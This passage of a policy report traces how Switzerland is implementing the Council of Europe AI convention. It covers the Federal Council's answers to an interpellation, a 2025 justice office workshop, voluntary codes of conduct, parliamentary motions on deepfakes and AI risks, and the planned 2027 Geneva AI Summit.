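Critics worried that the government would do too little. Soon after the decision, Marti asked in an interpellation (25.3199) whether a "weakening of the weakening" was coming, meaning minimal implementation of an already weak treaty. An interpellation obliges the Federal Council to answer questions but, unlike a motion, cannot instruct it to act. datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)* reproduces the nine questions and the answers of 14 May 2025.

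In the magazine Republik, civil society organisations had accused the negotiators of watering down the convention under pressure from the United States, and Switzerland of contributing to this. The interpellation's first question was how sensible that was, given the risk that the United States would never ratify the treaty.

The Federal Council answered that it had achieved the aims of its negotiating mandate, in particular a more uniform international legal framework. It said the flexible wording on private companies accommodates different legal systems, especially outside Europe, and so allows more countries to ratify. By then, Switzerland, the EU and 13 other states, including Canada and Japan, had signed the convention.

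In this answer, the Federal Council defended the compromise but did not refute the accusation. It did not deny that there had been American pressure, and it did not discuss what would happen if the United States stayed out. Its argument for broad membership is reasonable, but signatures alone are weak evidence for it, because the benefit depends on how many of these states ratify the convention and what they then require of companies.

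Another question in the interpellation was whether Switzerland would settle for the minimum or include private actors. The Federal Council said the rules would mainly affect the state, but that it would also hold private actors accountable where necessary if their use of AI could affect fundamental rights. That rules out a law for public authorities alone, but the Federal Council did not say how often companies would have to act.

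The Federal Council was even less specific about bans. The interpellation pointed out that the EU AI Act, unlike the convention, prohibits some uses, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). The Federal Council replied that its approach allowed it to ban particular practices if necessary, but it was too early to name any.

Another question was why the government was refraining from regulating product safety and liability. The Federal Council opposed a general law on the safety of AI products because it had decided against following the AI Act. It could still issue technical rules for products in particular sectors, or take AI into account when it revised existing laws. It did not address liability in this answer.

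The Federal Council denied that it put innovation before human rights, saying its objectives ranked equally. It acknowledged that the AI overview had left out sustainability and said it would study this separately. For instance, it supported a request for a report on whether AI's electricity consumption threatens the country's long-term energy strategy.

### The workshop of October 2025

On 27 October 2025 the Bundesamt für Justiz, the justice ministry's legal office, held a workshop on implementing the convention. Its preparatory papers, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), cover nine themes: impact assessment, red lines, democracy, equality and non-discrimination, automated decisions, technical standards and codes of conduct, supervision, transparency, and innovation and research. Each participant was to prepare two of them.

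The office asked how Switzerland could design an impact assessment procedure that detects risks early and prevents harm. Under the convention, this would involve repeated assessments and possibly tests before first use. The Bundesamt für Justiz said the impact assessment in the Data Protection Act is not enough, because some AI systems create risks without processing personal data and because the assessment does not directly cover some relevant rights, such as protection against discrimination, especially in the private sector.

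Enforcement is also limited. A company that fails to carry out a required assessment faces no immediate penalty. If the data protection commissioner hears of the case, he can order an assessment, back the order with the threat of a fine of up to 250,000 francs, and stop the processing. Companies should normally consult him when a high risk remains despite their precautions, but they can avoid this by consulting their own data protection adviser. As a result, private companies very rarely consult the commissioner.

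These details weaken the claim by Swico and the banks that existing law is largely sufficient. A company that ranks job applicants with AI may already have to assess the risks to their privacy, but the Data Protection Act doesn't clearly require it to check whether the ranking is biased.

The office also recognised that a new assessment has to be precise enough to prevent harm without becoming too cumbersome to use, and that it should not duplicate the existing one. The Council of Europe has developed a fairly detailed method called HUDERIA, which states can adapt as they wish.

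The office used the term "red lines" for possible bans, such as on emotion recognition and social scoring. It explained that a ban would affect the state and companies very differently. The constitution already forbids authorities to interfere with fundamental rights without a legal basis, or to violate the core of a right, so an additional statutory ban would be largely symbolic for them. These limits do not apply to private companies, so lawmakers would have to write explicit rules to ban a particular use. The office left politicians to decide on any bans and exceptions.

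The office saw less need for action on democracy. Swiss law protects voters' freedom to form their opinions before a vote, and courts can annul the result of a vote that was not free and fair. The office still mentioned rapid advances in disinformation and political profiling as challenges. Switzerland bans political advertising on radio and television but does not regulate it online. A separate bill on large online platforms is outside the office's AI work.

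On discrimination, the office asked what Swiss law needs to deal with biased algorithms. It noted that the convention creates no new fundamental rights, but that protection must be as effective when AI is involved as when it isn't. This standard is demanding because bias in AI systems is hard to prove.

### A later consultation

The Federal Council originally planned to open the consultation by the end of 2026. The Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* gives that date for both the draft law and a plan of voluntary measures. The Federal Council had already been asked in the interpellation why the draft would take so long. It replied that a law of this size needed the time, and that it also had to assess the effects of the regulation and perhaps its consequences for data protection. In October 2026, the Federal Office of Communications gave spring 2027 as the new date.

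The office's description of the draft lists risk assessment as well as transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. The Federal Chancellery had named only the last four, but as examples. The plan has probably not changed, since the convention requires risk management.

A delay of a few months is minor for a law that will take years, but it means Switzerland will almost certainly host the June 2027 summit without having ratified the convention. Consultations normally last at least three months, and parliament has to act afterwards.

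### Voluntary measures come first

The government has made more visible progress on measures that are not legally binding. On 10 February 2026 Federal Councillor Rösti chaired a meeting of the Digital Switzerland Advisory Board, where members of the government discuss digital policy with a changing group of people from business, academia, politics and civil society. According to the Swiss federal government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), participants discussed industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards that could help implement the convention. The media and energy industries contributed ideas on self-regulation.

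Rösti said that transparency and traceability were essential for public confidence in AI. He wanted room for innovation, but not at the expense of fundamental rights. The participants broadly welcomed the combination of legislation and voluntary measures, since voluntary measures can start sooner than laws, which usually take several years. This account comes from the government's own summary of the meeting, so it is limited evidence that the participants agreed, particularly the civil society groups.

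On 28 October 2026 the Federal Office of Communications presented a report and a guide. The report covers current and planned measures in sectors such as transport, energy, health and the media, and is based on a survey of all federal agencies. The guide is for associations and companies that want to write a code of conduct for AI. It contains a suggested procedure and model text at three levels of detail.

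The guide could make codes of conduct easier to write and compare. A company can still choose an undemanding code or none at all, and a published code does not by itself give a rejected job applicant a right to complain. The federal legal analysis had already doubted that voluntary measures alone would satisfy the convention in the private sector. Starting early on codes helps the industry politically, because associations can cite them as evidence when parliament debates how much legislation is needed.

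It is unclear whether Swico took part in the workshop or the advisory board meeting. The government named no associations in its account of the meeting. The guide is relevant to Swico, which has long promoted self-regulation, but Swico is not known to have helped write it.

### Pressure from parliament

In June 2026 the National Council voted to call for a law that would make AI providers stop their models from producing sexualised deepfakes at will, and for a body to test compliance, according to Netzwoche's *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes* (2026). Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings. The Council of States would also have to agree.

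The vote goes further than the government went in its answer on bans. It also differs from Swico's view that existing law is enough to deal with the misuse of images. Swiss criminal law can punish a person who misuses someone's identity, whatever the technology, but the National Council wanted the provider to prevent the image from being made. The EU has moved faster. Its ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

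That autumn, nearly 30 of the 246 members of parliament formed a group on AI, led by National Councillor Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party. According to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026), they formed it then because of the coming consultation and the summit. The group plans events during parliamentary sessions and visits to companies and institutions, so members can learn how people use AI in practice. Blunschy said parliament needed to understand the technology before deciding on its rules. He wanted good conditions for innovation and clear limits where necessary.

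Salesforce, a software company, and SwissAI, an association of AI users, support the group. Inside IT did not name Swico as a supporter. Its members may learn a lot from practitioners, but companies that sell or use AI have an interest in the outcome of the consultation. The group also plans to hear from experts in science and society, and its usefulness will depend partly on how much time it gives them.

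### The Geneva summit

The Geneva AI Summit, the fifth in a series of international summits on AI governance, will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. In *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) gives the two priorities as using AI for prosperity and progress, and ensuring that its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. The Federal Council put Fabiola Gianotti, a former director general of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out these aims. It expected the summit to cost nearly six million francs and said sponsors must have no influence, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

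In July 2026 Rösti called for international AI regulation within the leanest possible framework (*Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*, 2026). In September he told a digital policy forum in Bern that the AI summit would provide a framework for the Swiss debate but would not replace domestic policymaking. La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l'IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026) reported that his first aim for the summit was to promote Switzerland as a location for AI companies. Shortly before he spoke, the heads of several global technology companies had called for a slowdown to allow time to understand AI's dangers.

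Two days later, Baptiste Hurni, a Social Democrat in the Council of States, warned of the dangers of regulating AI too little in his newspaper column *IA* (Hurni, 2026). He argued that Switzerland had a decisive role to play as host of the summit.

The pressure soon spread beyond the left. Schurter (2026) reports in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that on 2 October, National Councillors from all parliamentary groups demanded that the summit focus on global AI risks. They wanted the Federal Council to work actively for minimum standards on the risks of the most capable models.

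These demands concern a different problem from the draft law, which has to protect people's rights when, for example, an employer or a public authority uses AI. The councillors were worried about severe risks from a small number of extremely capable models, which mostly come from foreign companies. Switzerland could hardly control these models by itself, so someone can support light regulation of Swiss companies and still want strict international rules for the models' developers.

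Linda de Ventura, a Social Democratic National Councillor, and 14 co-signatories submitted a motion calling on the Federal Council to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement, as ambitious as possible, to control these severe risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the Federal Council opposed the motion, although it shared some of its concerns.

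The Federal Council was more receptive to a set of motions from all parliamentary groups, apparently part of the same cross-party initiative as the October demands. Green National Councillor Gerhard Andrey, one of its backers, wrote on 25 November that the government had hesitated at first but now recommended accepting the proposal. Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, said that the initiative asked for an ambitious summit and funding for it. The government may find this easier to accept than de Ventura's motion because it seems to leave open whether the summit should produce a binding treaty.

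Andrey wants an international basis for dealing with extreme AI risks, as already exists for nuclear energy and large banks. He also wants independent testing, because developers now largely test their own models. He thinks the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could do this in Switzerland, much as the Spiez Laboratory does for chemical and biological hazards. For research, he proposes a decentralised "AI CERN" to which Switzerland would contribute its open-source language model Apertus and its supercomputer Alps.

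Andrey's argument for testing also applies to the domestic debate, where Swico and the government expect self-regulation to build trust in AI. He thinks trust requires someone independent to check the companies' work. He also hopes the summit will push Switzerland to decide what role it wants to play in AI. The government supports the cross-party motions, but parliament may not adopt them.
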